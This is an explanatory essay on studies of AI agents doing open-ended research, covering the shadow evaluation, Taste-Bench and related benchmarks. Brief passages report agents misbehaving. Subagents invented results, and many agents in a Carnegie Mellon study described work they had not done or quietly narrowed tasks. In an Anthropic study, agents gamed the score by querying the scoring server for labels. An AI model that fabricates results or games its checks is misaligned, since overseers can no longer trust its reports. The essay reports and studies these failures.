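Kirgis and colleagues belong to CRUX, the group that ran the iPhone app trial, and they call their new method a shadow evaluation. They give an agent the central question of a research paper that isn't public yet, so the agent can't look up the findings. The researchers who wrote the paper have spent months on the same question, and they review the agent's work as if it were a conference submission.

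The method is meant to avoid the weaknesses of two older ones. Most benchmarks give the agent a fixed score to improve, so it never has to decide what to measure. Some developers have sent AI-written papers to conferences for blind review. The Tokyo company Sakana AI submitted three to a workshop in 2025, and one scored above the acceptance threshold. But conference reviews are inconsistent. When NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, had two committees judge the same papers, they disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions. A rerun would have rejected about half of the accepted papers. A developer can also submit many papers and report only the acceptances.

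Both research questions came from papers submitted to NeurIPS 2026. The "Personas" paper is about whether people can break a language model's personality down into traits and control each one by changing the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. The agent had to find a way to shift a trait, check whether traits could be combined independently, and test at least one behaviour it hadn't trained directly.

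The other paper concerns TabPFN and similar models, which make predictions from tables of data, such as clinical or financial records. Their accuracy can drop without warning when new data differ from the examples they were given. The agent had to design an alarm that would go off when accuracy fell but not when the data changed harmlessly. The alarm had to work without the correct answers for the new data and make use of something specific to this kind of model.

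Each agent ran Claude Opus 4.8 in OpenClaw, with a Linux computer, web access and paid GPU time. It could start subagents, keep a research log, and check its spending and remaining time at any point. It could get feedback from three outside AI reviewing tools and from a subagent that was given only the finished paper and a NeurIPS review form.

People intervened in three ways. They fixed a fault in OpenClaw that crashed the agents' sessions, extended the original 120-hour deadline by 24 hours, and asked the agents to rewrite their finished papers because the prose was hard to follow. They gave no advice specific to either research question.

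### Two clear rejections

David Africa of the UK AI Security Institute, an author of the Personas paper, and Viet Nguyen of the University of Toronto, an author of the TabPFN paper, gave these grades:

| Criterion | Personas | TabPFN |
|---|---|---|
| Quality | 2/4 | 1/4 |
| Clarity | 1/4 | 2/4 |
| Significance | 2/4 | 2/4 |
| Originality | 3/4 | 2/4 |
| Overall | 2/6 (reject) | 1/6 (strong reject) |
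| Reviewer's confidence | 4/5 | 5/5 |

Africa found the agent's experiments bizarre and thought the agent had justified its choices after seeing the results. He also didn't see the purpose of the work, since the paper more or less conceded that changing a model's weights was no better than an existing way of steering it.

Nguyen's main objection was that the agent had tried a few signals from inside the model and concluded from their failure that no such signal could work. The alarm it recommended instead largely repeated earlier methods. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the alarm scored 0.76 on artificially altered data but only 0.60 on real changes in data.

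The agents' literature searches impressed both reviewers, but the finished papers made little use of them. The Personas paper cited 16 works, while the original paper cited 52. The agents' first hypotheses also resembled the reviewers' own early ideas. Africa considered one finding significant, that a model can learn the style of harmful answers without starting to give harmful advice. The agents could evidently find reasonable starting points, so the logs of what they did next are more informative than the grades.

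### From the first plan to the final draft

The Personas agent planned to compare three methods during 42 hours of exploration. It got some positive results from the first method, ignored the other two and stopped exploring after 5 hours. Kirgis and colleagues had seen agents commit too early in trial runs, and the problem persisted even though they told these agents not to start writing for 48 hours unless a subagent judged the exploration sufficient.

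The agent wanted to show that a trained trait would carry over into behaviour it hadn't trained. An early test found no such effect, so the agent switched to claiming that the trait doesn't carry over, and put a lot of resources into confirming this in larger models. Its AI reviewer first gave the paper 3 out of 10, and the agent ran the stronger experiments the reviewer asked for. A later comparison with a rival method overturned the paper's main claim. The agent then declared the paper finished, although its reviewer still rated it below a weak accept. In the extra 24 hours, it spent nine hours testing a new method and reported that it failed.

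The TabPFN agent discarded six approaches within 14 hours and settled on its main finding 40 hours earlier than planned. It then went through ten rounds of AI review and revision, each ending in a "weak reject". Both agents responded to serious criticism mainly by narrowing their claims and adding caveats.

Dropping an idea after a small test is a poor decision if the test would probably miss a real effect. To take invented numbers, suppose an approach has a 30% chance of working, and a small test detects a working approach 40% of the time and never gives a false positive. If the test finds nothing, the chance that the approach works is still

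0.3 × 0.6 / (0.3 × 0.6 + 0.7) ≈ 20%.

A larger test that detects 90% of working approaches would reduce this to 4%. The agents could have paid for larger tests. They spent about $1,130 and $1,235 of their $3,000 budgets, according to R&D World's *AI agents with $3,000 budget flunk open-ended AI research assignment*.

In the TabPFN run, the agent was probably right to drop the signals it tried, since Nguyen knew from his own research that they don't work. Its mistake was to conclude from their failure that no other signal would work either. It also stopped looking when it had more than 100 hours left.

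### Five recurring mistakes

Kirgis and colleagues sort the agents' failures into five overlapping groups. They spent over a hundred hours on the agents' logs, according to *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan's essay on the study.

The agents had poor judgement about what publishable research requires. The Personas agent hand-picked five traits, such as cheerful and verbose, and measured them mainly by counting words from a list for each trait. It had trained the model on text typical of those traits, so the scores could rise just because the model had learned the vocabulary. Africa pointed out that the results didn't hold when the agent went from five traits to ten.

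The agents also responded to criticism without much creativity. The TabPFN agent's own reviewer wrote that failure with six hand-designed statistics did not prove there was nothing to find. This was essentially Nguyen's objection, yet the agent submitted the paper with the claim still in it. Part of the problem was that the AI reviews listed serious objections among many minor ones, and the agents gave both similar weight. When the outside tools disagreed, both agents trusted the most lenient one too much.

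Neither agent backtracked far enough. They reran experiments or added checks, but never started over. The TabPFN agent could have started subagents that knew nothing of its failed attempts and asked them for new approaches. It routinely used subagents for other jobs, but rarely for this.

The agents were also bad at judging what they could still do with the resources they had left. One agent declared its project complete seven hours before the deadline, shortly after its reviewer had rejected the paper again. When the agents first stopped, they even listed in their reports what they would do with more time. Kirgis and colleagues suspect that models trained on human writing are bad at estimating how much an agent can do in an hour. An agent can revise a paper hundreds of times in an afternoon, which no person could do.

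Finally, the agents lost track of their instructions. Early in the run they acknowledged the rules on exploration, but they later ignored them. Both papers ran to ten pages, over the nine-page limit, so NeurIPS would have rejected them without review. Each agent had one paid credit for the best reviewing tool, and one agent never used its credit. On a run this long, a scaffold has to compress the model's record of earlier work to make room for more, and instructions can get lost in the process.

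The coauthors disagree about the cause. Some think the agents lacked creativity, while others think they got stuck on early conclusions. Fresh subagents might help an agent that is stuck, but they wouldn't help much if the model has no better ideas.

The agents' failures were mostly in choosing a direction. They handled the rest of the work well, and the evidence of trouble there is much weaker. They ran hundreds of experiments and fixed nearly every technical fault themselves, including a missing directory that kept crashing four rented machines. When a new result seemed to reverse the TabPFN paper's negative finding, the agent checked the statistics and found an error. Subagents invented or misrepresented results five times, and the main agent caught every case. Kirgis and colleagues found no sign that the agents had faked a more attractive result. If anything, the agents were quick to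 give up attractive claims.

### The repeat with GPT-5.6 Sol

Kirgis and colleagues also gave the TabPFN question to GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, OpenAI's own scaffold, to see whether a different model or scaffold would avoid these mistakes. The agent had the same amount of time and money, and if it stopped before using up either, the scaffold restarted it with a new review of its draft.

This agent had the opposite problem and spent its $3,000 too quickly, running out in just over two days with nearly 100 hours left. It spent most of the money trying one hypothesis after another before it began testing a candidate at scale. It had a few hundred dollars left for writing the paper. Its experiments were again too small, and it made no new contribution.

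The repeat run improved on the first TabPFN run in one respect. Its agent used a dataset that had changed naturally, while the first agent had relied almost entirely on artificial changes. The repeat makes it less likely that OpenClaw or Opus 4.8 alone caused the failures. It also suggests that telling agents to spend more wouldn't be enough, since this agent spent its whole budget and still ran too few large tests.

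### What the coauthors had predicted

Before the main runs, the team asked twelve coauthors what they expected. The coauthors knew the scaffold but not the research questions. Eleven of them answered questions about whether specific events would occur in at least one run.

| Prediction | Coauthors' answers | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| A weak accept or better | Median chance of 30% | Two rejections |
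| A novel, defensible answer, or one that impressed the reviewers, even if not publishable | Median chance of 60% | Minor findings of interest, but no real answer |
| Shortcuts that a skilled researcher would avoid | 10 of 12 said yes | Both agents took them |
| A loop of errors the agent couldn't resolve | 9 of 11 expected it | None |
| Selective reporting of results | 7 of 11 expected it | No significant case found |
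| Obvious formatting mistakes | 7 of 11 expected them | Both papers broke the page limit |
| Misreporting or lying about an experiment | 4 of 11 expected it | Subagents did, but the main agent corrected them |

Two rejections are weak evidence about whether 30% was a good forecast. If each paper had an independent 30% chance of acceptance, both would be rejected 49% of the time. With a 10% chance each, both would be rejected 81% of the time, so the result supports the lower forecast only slightly. One coauthor gave a 95% chance of success, which is very hard to reconcile with two rejections.

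The answers about how the agents would fail are more useful. Seven of the twelve respondents thought that if the agents fell short, the main cause would be a lack of creativity and judgement, and the logs largely support this. The respondents, who work on AI research, evaluation or policy, underestimated the agents' execution more than their decisions. Their clearest mistake was to expect much worse engineering than the agents produced.

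### Objections to the result

The study includes only five runs, on two machine learning questions. Two of the five were trial runs with the model's extended reasoning turned off. This is enough to show that these mistakes happen, but not how often, or whether they are as common in other fields.

The graders weren't neutral. They knew that an AI system had written the papers, had their own solutions to the same questions, and were coauthors of the study. Africa had also taken part in the prediction survey, and Stephan Rabanser belonged to both the core research team and the group that wrote the original TabPFN paper. Some of the grades may therefore be too low. But the graders gave specific objections that others can check, and a reader would have to reject most of them to think either paper publishable. The agents' own AI reviewers raised many of the same objections, but this is weaker support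 than it seems, because they never accepted a draft and might not have recognised a good one.

A larger gap in the design is that no person attempted the questions under the same conditions. The original authors worked for months and used far more computing time. Kirgis and colleagues reply that the agents didn't use all the time and computing they had, and that the reviewers complained about the choice of experiments, not the number. This is a good answer to the claim that the agents just needed more time, but it doesn't show that a skilled researcher would have written a publishable paper in six days.

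The agents also had to submit papers, even though they rated their own below the bar. They couldn't report that they had found no answer, which may have pushed the TabPFN agent towards presenting its failed attempts as a general finding. A version of the test that let agents abstain would show whether they can recognise when they have nothing worth publishing.

Problems with the scaffold may have made some mistakes worse. The OpenClaw bug forced 14 resets in the TabPFN run and 5 in the Personas run, and the agent lost part of its working record each time. Those losses could easily have contributed to the agent forgetting instructions. They are less likely to explain its poor choices, because the two papers had similar flaws despite the difference in resets. Huxiu's *别想了，AI还不能帮你做研究* (2026), a Chinese reprint of a report by *Nature*, reports the objection that a scaffold with tighter constraints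 would fix some of the problems. Eleven of the twelve coauthors also thought that a better scaffold would or might turn a failure into at least a moderate success.

After the trial runs, the team asked Claude Fable 5 to improve the scaffold so that the same mistakes wouldn't recur. It made sweeping changes based on single examples, much as the research agents had, and none seemed to address the main problems. People with more time might still build a better scaffold.

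Kirgis and colleagues couldn't test the strongest model, Fable 5, as a researcher because Anthropic limits its abilities in frontier AI research. They also disclose that some core team members are known for doubting that AI systems will soon improve themselves in a runaway process. These doubts could have affected which questions they chose and how they read the logs. They have released the reviews, the survey answers and, for the paper that is now public, the detailed logs. Kapoor and Narayanan want people who disagree with them to join the core team for later studies.

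The study is good evidence that Opus 4.8 made poor research decisions on these two questions, but weak evidence about the limits of AI agents in general.

### Newer models and other fields

Opus 4.8 is no longer Anthropic's newest model, and Kirgis and colleagues plan to run more papers with GPT-5.6 Sol, Opus 5 and Fable 5. "Into the Unknown", a Carnegie Mellon University study, has already tested newer models on open questions in other sciences. Ten scientists from US national laboratories set 15 problems in fields such as plasma physics and materials science, and nine agents attempted each one.

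None of the 135 resulting papers met all of the scientists' criteria, and 114 had integrity problems, according to EconoTimes' *Carnegie Mellon Researchers Find Integrity Problems in 114 AI Research Papers* (2026). Inc. Russia reports that in most of these cases, the agent described work it hadn't done. GPT-6 Astra did best, with 11 of its 15 papers free of integrity problems, followed by GPT-5.6 Sol with six and Claude Opus 5.5 with four. Every paper from the other six models, including Opus 4.8, had integrity problems.

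Some of the mistakes closely resemble those in the shadow evaluation. Agents often documented a problem instead of solving it, and in 21 cases they narrowed the task without saying so. There was no time limit, yet Astra's median run lasted only 1.3 hours. More time might not have helped, since two of the models that worked longest did badly.

These results are somewhat uncertain because Astra judged all the papers, including its own. Scientists agreed with all of its verdicts on the direction of the research, but with only about two-thirds of those on scientific quality. Unlike these papers, which had a high rate of false claims, the ones Opus 4.8 wrote for Kirgis and colleagues were honest. They had told the main agent to check its subagents' work, which may explain part of the difference.

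Gusev and Bernal Neira (2026), two researchers at Purdue University, are much more optimistic. In *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers*, they describe giving groups of agents a topic or a whole field, access to the literature and an instruction to make useful progress without stopping, but no scientific ideas. Within weeks the agents had written research notes, draft papers and formal proofs in five areas of optimisation theory and physical science. Gusev and Bernal Neira found no major scientific error in the part of this work they had checked.

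They estimate that checking everything would take months, so the share of good work is unknown. They also chose the fields and judged the results themselves. Theory is probably a favourable case, because an agent can test some of its claims by computation or with a proof assistant, a program that checks each step of a proof. A large group of agents can also produce valuable results even if many of its attempts fail, whereas each agent in the shadow evaluation had to turn one question into one good paper.

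Gusev and Bernal Neira argue that a failure measured on one model is evidence only about that model at that date. Queen and Zou (2026) provide some support for this in *The shelf life of LLM findings*, which retested 50 widely cited findings about language models on 20 newer models. They found that 44% of the effects had largely disappeared and another 34% had weakened. The findings that lasted mostly concerned preferences and judgement, so the mistakes in the shadow evaluation might last longer than most. This is only a guess, because those findings aren't about long research projects.

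Newer models already do very well when someone else has formulated the question precisely. *Astra Held Its Ground (Truth)* (Tabarrok, 2026) describes 50 unpublished physics problems with checkable answers. Each would typically take a world expert up to about a day. GPT-6 Astra got 98% of them right, at an average cost of less than $3 each.

### Anthropic's agents with a fixed score

Anthropic has run two studies in which agents did longer research on problems that people had chosen in advance. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) announced the first in April. That study was about weak-to-strong supervision, the problem of training a strong model with only a weaker model to supervise it. Researchers use this as a stand-in for the future problem of people supervising AI systems more capable than themselves.

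The score was the share of a performance gap that a training method recovers:

share recovered = (S − W) / (C − W)

If a weak model scored 60 and a strong model trained on correct answers scored 80, the gap would be 20 points. The same strong model, trained with only the weak model's supervision, would score 64.6 if it recovered 23% of that gap and 79.4 if it recovered 97%.

Nine agents running Claude Opus 4.6 recovered 97% in five days, according to Claw Times. Two Anthropic researchers had recovered 23% in seven days. The agents' work cost $18,000, or about $22 per agent-hour. Anthropic concluded that automating this kind of research is already practical.

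The agents sometimes found ways to raise the score without solving the problem, so someone still had to check that a higher score meant better research. *Autonomous Claude Researchers Unlock Near-Full Model Potential in Lab* describes one agent that guessed the most common answers to maths questions and another that queried the scoring server to discover the correct labels. It also reports that the gains didn't carry over beyond the laboratory.

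The second study, from August 2026, dealt with this problem more thoroughly. Anthropic gave its automated researchers ten faults in how models behave, such as deception and flattery, and asked them to find training methods that would reduce each fault without making the model less capable. The agents succeeded on all ten. On deception, they closed 85% of the gap between the model's original score and a perfect one, while human researchers closed 20%.

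The best methods also worked on safety tests that the agents hadn't seen, in simulated conversations designed to provoke bad behaviour, and on models more than four times larger than the ones the agents had used, so the agents probably hadn't just learned to exploit the original tests. The comparison with people is harder to interpret. Anthropic's technical account describes it as a comparison with experienced researchers' ideas, but the agents reached their result by repeatedly testing and revising methods. They may have had better ideas or just more chances to improve them.

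### Why the results differ so much

The fixed score is a more likely reason for the gap between these studies and the shadow evaluation than model strength, which can't explain the first Anthropic study's results because Opus 4.6 is older than Opus 4.8. That explanation fits Greenblatt's view that agents do best on work they can check with little effort. An agent with a score also doesn't have to judge whether its evidence would convince an expert, because people made that decision when they chose the score.

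But the studies differ in several other ways. Anthropic used nine agents in its first study and gave them different starting points so that they wouldn't all pursue the same idea, which directly counters the early commitment that spoiled both shadow runs. It also spent about 15 times as much on model use as either Opus 4.8 agent did. Anthropic's agents had to beat two people who had worked on the problem for a week, whereas the CRUX agents had to match papers that had taken months of work, so the same agent could pass one test and fail the other.

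Agents can have trouble finding good ideas even when they have a score to improve, as Greenblatt's did on the AI research task that experts had already optimised. Anthropic's problems may have had more room for easy improvements, since the human scores on them were low.

The TabPFN question would allow a direct test. Researchers could collect datasets that have changed in harmful and harmless ways, and score each alarm by how well it distinguishes the two kinds of change. All the agents would have the same model, budget and starting ideas, but half would see their scores on some of these datasets as they worked, while the other half would have to design their own tests. The researchers would keep the remaining datasets hidden for the final comparison. If the agents that saw their scores kept searching and found better alarms, the main problem in the shadow evaluation was probably that the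 agents couldn't tell how well they were doing. If they also gave up after a day, a shortage of ideas or a failure to backtrack would be a better explanation.

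## Choosing the better direction partway through a task

The logs from the shadow evaluation suggest that the agent chose poor directions, but each log follows only one path, and nobody knows how the agent would have done on another. Two tests measure this choice more directly. In both, researchers stop a real piece of work at a decision point, show a model everything up to then and ask which direction to take next. The model doesn't carry out its answer, so poor execution can't lower its score.

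### How Taste-Bench finds its forks

In *The Tasteful Agent*, Pan, Liu and colleagues (2026) call an agent's ability to make good decisions in long tasks "taste", and they built Taste-Bench to measure it. Expert judges would be expensive, so they use the later part of each run to tell which direction was better.

One way uses parallel attempts, two runs of the same task of which one succeeded and one failed. GPT-5.6 Sol reads both runs and looks for the point where they went different ways from an equivalent position. Call the two directions 1 and 2, and let E₁ and E₂ be what the runs went on to produce, such as test results. If U turns these results into a score, the correct answer is

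y = arg max U(Eᵢ), for i = 1 or 2

which just means the direction whose run scored higher.

The other way uses detours, in which a single agent tried one direction, ran into a failure and then completed the task by another route. Sol has to quote four passages in order: the commitment to the first direction, the failure, the commitment to the second direction and the evidence of success. Software checks that the quotes are real. The question is then set at the point just before the agent committed to the first direction. Detours reveal mistakes that the agent corrected, unlike parallel attempts, which reveal mistakes it never noticed.

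The engineering forks come from 2,677 runs by GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 agents on SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark of long software tasks. The research forks come from 1,132 runs by older models on AI research tasks, which METR had published. Sol kept 1,809 of the 4,657 candidate forks it found and rejected the rest, for example because a crash or a typo explained the different outcomes.

Pan and colleagues then used four other models to filter the questions in two steps. First, the models saw only the two options, without the task, and the team dropped any question that all four answered correctly. One dropped question offered a choice between a general program and one that returned only three memorised answers. This left 729 questions, and the team kept those where all four models agreed with the label after reading the full record. The final set has 502 questions, 390 on engineering and 112 on research.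 Of the 502, 330 come from detours.

### One fork from start to finish

In one research task, an agent had a table with five columns, X1 to X5, and had to find the exact formula that produced a sixth column, Y. The formula used at most five operations from a fixed list, which included addition, logarithms and cosine. Every prediction had to be correct to within a millionth.

The agent had worked out that Y was very close to 1/X4 plus a remainder. The remainder ranged from 0.541 to 1.000, averaged 0.840 and fell as X3 rose. The agent could either apply each permitted function to X3 and check whether the result matched the remainder, or fit a straight line relating the remainder to X3 and use it to guide simple additions and subtractions.

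The agent first chose the straight line, but the closest formula it could write under the rules, 1/X4 + 1 − X3, was wrong by up to 0.54. It then tried the functions and found Y = 1/X4 + cos(X3), which was correct on all 1,000 rows, so trying the functions is labelled as the correct choice.

Someone could have predicted this. The rules gave the agent no direct way to write a fitted slope such as −0.469, so a straight line was unlikely to be exact. For inputs spread evenly between 0 and 1, cosine ranges from 0.540 to 1 and averages 0.841, almost exactly the figures the agent already had. The agent still recovered from every detour and finished the task, so these questions are about wasted effort more than failure.

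### What a score of 59.7% means

Sol scored 59.7%, the highest of the 14 models that Pan and colleagues tested. Each question had two options. Because many models change their answer when the options swap places, Pan's team asked every question twice, once in each order, and counted it as correct only if the model was right both times. Random guessing therefore scores 25% (0.5 × 0.5) rather than 50%, and always picking the first option scores zero.

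The average over the two orders gives the share of single choices that were right:

| Model | Right in both orders | Average over single orders |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 59.7% | 65.2% |
| GPT-5.5 | 59.5% | 64.6% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 55.5% | 60.3% |
| Grok 4.5 | 54.6% | 62.0% |
| GLM-5.2 | 53.9% | 64.0% |
| Random guessing | 25% | 50% |

These figures weight engineering and research equally. GLM-5.2 made nearly as many correct single choices as Sol. It ranks lower mainly because it changed its answer when the order of the options changed on 101 questions, compared with 54 for Sol.

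Sol picks the better direction about two times in three, and most of its errors aren't guesses. It was right in both orders on 292 questions, in one order on 54 and in neither on 156. If Sol had guessed independently each time on some questions, it would have given one right answer and one wrong on half of them, and two wrong answers on a quarter. The 54 mixed results would imply 108 guessed questions, 27 of them wrong twice. That leaves 129 of the questions it got wrong twice, about a quarter of the test, where Sol consistently preferred the direction that had done worse.

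The test includes a detour fork only where an agent went wrong, and the first filter removed many questions with an obvious answer, so these results don't mean that models make bad choices a third of the time in ordinary work. Engineering detours were the hardest group. The 14 models averaged 35.9% on them, compared with 58.1% on engineering forks from parallel attempts.

The test is easier than real work in one respect, because the model sees both directions. A working agent has to think of the better direction itself, which the TabPFN agent never did. On 47.4% of the engineering detours, GPT-5.5 chose the better direction in both orders of presentation, although agents running GPT-5.5 or GPT-5.4 had taken all of those detours. Seeing the alternative in writing may have helped.

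Pan and colleagues also compared models' Taste-Bench scores with their scores on SWE-bench Verified. Across 11 models, the correlation was 0.63, with a 95% interval from 0.04 to 0.89. For the engineering forks alone, it was 0.37, and the interval included zero. The four best models on SWE-bench Verified were within 4 points of each other on that benchmark but 10.7 points apart on Taste-Bench. The ability to choose a direction may therefore be partly separate from the ability to finish a task, though 11 models are too few to tell how separate.

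### Forks where the evidence comes later

GPT-5.5 sorted the forks by how far ahead someone would need to see before the better direction became clear. Scores fell steeply as the evidence moved later:

| What makes the better direction clear | Questions | Mean of 14 models | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| A decisive fact already visible | 158 | 62.3% | 79.7% |
| Several visible hints taken together | 219 | 42.9% | 57.5% |
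| The next observation | 56 | 31.5% | 44.6% |
| A completed check or further work | 69 | 21.0% | 21.7% |

More reasoning didn't help across all the questions combined. Sol scored 56.2% at its lowest reasoning setting and 56.0% at its highest. GPT-5.6 Luna, another model from the same family, rose from 43.4% with no reasoning to 45.6% with the most, a difference that could easily be chance. Luna did improve on the research forks, from 43.8% to 54.5%, but that gain was only 12 questions. Both models reasoned longest about the forks with the latest evidence, where they did worst.

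Part of the fall may come from how GPT-5.5 sorted the forks, since it had the correct answers when it did so. If it found an answer unconvincing, it would tend to put that fork in the group where only later work could justify the answer, and a model with similar tendencies would get the same question wrong.

The forks with the latest evidence also account for only 54 of the 210 questions that Sol got wrong in at least one order. For another 125, GPT-5.5 judged that the model already had the information it needed.

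### Labels based on hindsight

The labels record which run did better, which isn't always the run with the better decision. In the earlier invented example, reorganising a program's data succeeds 70% of the time and a quick patch succeeds 40% of the time. Pan and colleagues use only pairs of parallel runs with opposite outcomes, and in 22% of such pairs the quick patch would be labelled as better. A judge who knew the success rates and always chose the better approach would therefore score only 78%. If the success rates were 60% and 50%, the same judge would score 60%.

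The real error rate should be lower, because Sol had instructions to reject forks where luck explained the result, but that depends on how well Sol read the logs. The four filtering models add little protection against luck, since Pan's team showed them which run had passed and asked which option had produced the better outcome.

Two people also reviewed 100 questions, including 30 that the filters had removed. They first chose a direction, or said they were unsure, without seeing the outcome. Then they read summaries of what had happened and judged which decision was better. Of their 172 clear second-stage judgements, 170 agreed with the labels. Since the reviewers knew the outcomes by then, this agreement mainly shows that the labels match people's judgements in hindsight.

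Pan and colleagues report only people's second answers. The first answers would have shown how well people choose at the same forks, so without them there is no human score to compare with Sol's. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026), a separate benchmark despite its similar name, does include a human comparison. Experienced researchers compared pairs of AI safety research proposals. On 92 pairs, the estimated agreement among people was 77%, while Claude Fable 5 agreed with them on 60%. This suggests that people still judge research directions better, at least by other researchers' standards. But nobody had to choose partway through a task, and answers were scored against researchers' opinions rather than how the research turned out.

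Researchers can get cleaner labels if they can restore the exact state of the work at a fork. *Davinci-Tool* (2026), which deals with training agents to use tools, describes a way to do this. It restores the same state for each of three options and runs each one onward. Chance enters only at the fork, because afterwards the model always takes its most probable next step. With B forks and K options at each, this needs at most

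1 + B(K − 1)

runs, since the original run already covers one option at every fork. Ten forks with three options each would need 21 runs. The method still gives each option only one continuation, so it can't show how often a direction would succeed.

### Anthropic's test on its own researchers

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes a similar test that compares models' choices with those of human researchers. Anthropic looked at sessions from January to March 2026 in which its researchers had worked with Claude on open-ended problems, such as finding out why a training run kept crashing. It found 129 moments where the researcher's direction took the session off course for a while. Anthropic then gave various Claude models only the work before each detour and asked them to propose a next step. A separate Claude, which could see how the session had ended, judged whether the model or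 the researcher had the better idea.

Anthropic compared its models' choices with researchers' choices at moments it had deliberately picked where the human choice could be improved, and it warns that the comparison isn't like for like. Claude Opus 4.5, its best model in November 2025, beat the researcher's choice 51% of the time, and Claude Mythos Preview, from April 2026, beat it 64% of the time. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reported the 51% figure as the share of "difficult junctures" at which Claude had matched human judgement, which makes it sound like a comparison on equal terms.

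This selection makes a large difference. Suppose people choose well at 80% of forks and a model at 60%, independently of each other. At 100 forks, the expected results are:

| | Model chooses well | Model chooses badly |
|---|---|---|
| Person chooses well | 48 | 32 |
| Person chooses badly | 12 | 8 |

If a test included only the 20 forks where people chose badly, the model would make the better choice at 12 of them, or 60%. Over all 100 forks, however, the person makes the better choice 32 times and the model 12 times. If their errors are independent, the selective test's result depends only on how often the model chooses well, so it would still be 60% if people chose well 99% of the time.

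Anthropic ran the same test on 127 moments where the researcher's move was already strong. There the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time. If a share s of all moments were like these and the rest were like the original 129, the judge would prefer Mythos Preview's suggestion in roughly

0.20s + 0.64(1 − s)

of cases. This falls below half once more than 32% of the researchers' moves are strong. If 80% are strong, it is 29%. The estimate is rough because many real moments lie between the two groups. A model that doesn't beat a strong move may also have proposed much the same thing.

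The judge was a Claude model, so it might simply have favoured suggestions from other Claude models. The extra moments help address this worry, because a judge with a strong bias of that kind should have favoured those suggestions over strong human moves too. But the judge was also given the ending, so it could score a suggestion highly for happening to point towards the solution, even if nothing at the time supported it. It was also comparing an untried idea with a step whose disappointing results were in the record. To show how high a score could realistically go, Anthropic added a "practical ceiling" from answers written by a model that had read the whole session.

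The trend is more informative than any single score. All nine models were compared with the same human choices at the same moments, so the selection of moments can't by itself explain why newer models did better. With 129 moments, each score has a standard error of about 4 percentage points, and the 13-point gain is about twice the standard error of the difference. The gain is probably a real improvement in what the judge measures, although newer models may also have learned to write in a way that the judge scores higher. We can't tell from the trend when models will choose better than researchers in ordinary work.

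### Short-sighted choices or unforeseeable outcomes

There are two main explanations for the poor scores at forks where the evidence comes late. One is that language models favour whatever looks best at the moment. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why Reasoning Fails to Plan*, argue that when a model reasons step by step, it in effect gives each available action a a local score û in the current state s and takes the highest:

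choice(s) = arg max û(s, a)

Suppose one action scores 0.9 but leads to a dead end, while another scores 0.6 and leads to a reward of 100 one step later. An agent that picks the highest-scoring action takes the first and gets nothing. It would make the same choice if the reward were a million, so there is no limit to how much it can lose. Beam search keeps several paths open but ranks them by the same local scores, so it drops the best path at the first step if enough dead ends score higher. Looking one step ahead would reveal the reward. Wang and colleagues prove general versions of all three results.

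They also tested the idea on questions that an agent answers by following links through a network of facts. Each network contained a path to the answer. The researchers looked at how often agents fell for traps, first moves with a high immediate score and a poor long-term result:

| Method | Took a trap at the first step | Recovered after the first error |
|---|---|---|
| Best next step | 55.6% | 5.4% |
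| Beam search | 71.9% | 11.4% |
| Short lookahead | 23.6% | 22.4% |
| FLARE | 17.8% | 29.7% |

The researchers' own planning method, FLARE, simulates possible futures, usually three steps deep, and uses the results to score the first move. The agent then takes only that move and plans again. On the hardest set of questions, FLARE raised average accuracy from 59.8% to 71.8%. All the methods did about equally well when the researchers forced a correct first move, and all of them failed when the researchers forced a trap. This is good evidence that early short-sighted choices caused the failures in this setting.

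The paper is weaker evidence about current frontier models. Its main experiments used Llama 3.1 and GPT-4o models in a simple, predictable environment. Its proofs also concern local scores that ignore the future, but a model's scores can account for it, just as a strong chess player's first impression of a move already reflects much of what is likely to follow.

Results from Wang and colleagues support this objection. In ALFWorld, a simulated household where agents do chores by giving text commands, an ordinary prompted agent succeeded 61.3% of the time, and one with FLARE reached 77.8%. A model trained with reinforcement learning to think before acting reached 77.4% without FLARE's search. Training can apparently give a model much of the foresight it needs.

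The other explanation is that nobody could have foreseen the outcome. Pan and colleagues lean towards this view, since extra reasoning can't reveal evidence that doesn't exist yet. In one of their forks, an agent had to repair a language model with one large corrupted table of numbers. The numbers were fairly consistently about 0.59 times the size of those in an intact smaller model, which suggested that someone had scaled them down. The agent could rescale the table or retrain it, but retraining had timed out earlier. Rescaling looked sensible, but it reduced the model's error only from 10.5 to 10.1, while retraining reduced it to 7.4.

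The 25% baseline applies only to a model that guesses afresh each time, and Sol seldom changes its answer. If outcomes were unforeseeable, a model that gave the same answer in both orders would be right about half the time. Of the 69 forks with the latest evidence, Sol got only 15 right in both orders. Unless at least 39 of its 54 changes of answer were on these forks, Sol chose the losing direction in both orders more often than the winning one, which unforeseeable outcomes alone wouldn't produce.

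Short-sightedness would explain this, but so could the way Pan and colleagues collected the forks. Detours make up 45 of the 69 forks. Suppose two approaches are equally likely to work, and agents prefer the first because it is quicker to write. A detour question arises only when the first approach fails and the second works, so the second is always the correct answer. A model with the same preference would get every one of these questions wrong, even though the preference does no harm overall. Anthropic's test has the same selection effect, but here it counts against the models.

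We therefore can't tell from the scores on late-evidence forks which explanation is right. Neither fits Sol's 125 misses at forks where the answer was supposedly clear from the work so far. If GPT-5.5 classified those forks roughly correctly, Sol had the evidence and weighed it badly, as the agent with the formula did.

A better test would restart the work many times in each direction to measure the odds, then ask experts to choose from the same starting point. If experts did clearly better than models, the outcomes were at least partly foreseeable. If experts did no better than chance, an agent's best decision would usually be to try both directions on a small scale before committing to one, which Taste-Bench doesn't allow.

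### Training a model to choose better

A model could learn to choose better only if the work before a fork contained useful clues or the forks had some other regular pattern. Pan and colleagues tried to teach this to Qwen3.6-27B, a fairly small model with freely available weights. They used distillation, which trains one model (the student) to imitate another (the teacher). Both started as the same model, but only the teacher saw which direction had worked. The teacher wrote out its reasoning and its choice, and the student learned to produce similar reasoning from the question alone. Training on just the answers would have made it easier for the student to memorise them without learning how to judge.

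The researchers split the 390 engineering questions into two halves with no tasks in common, then trained a student on each half and tested it on the other. The share of questions answered correctly in both orders rose from 30.0% to 47.9%, level with GLM-5.2 on the same questions and slightly above Claude Opus 5. When each order was scored separately, average accuracy rose from 42.7% to 62.4%. It reached 92.9% on the questions used for training, so the student had also memorised a good deal.

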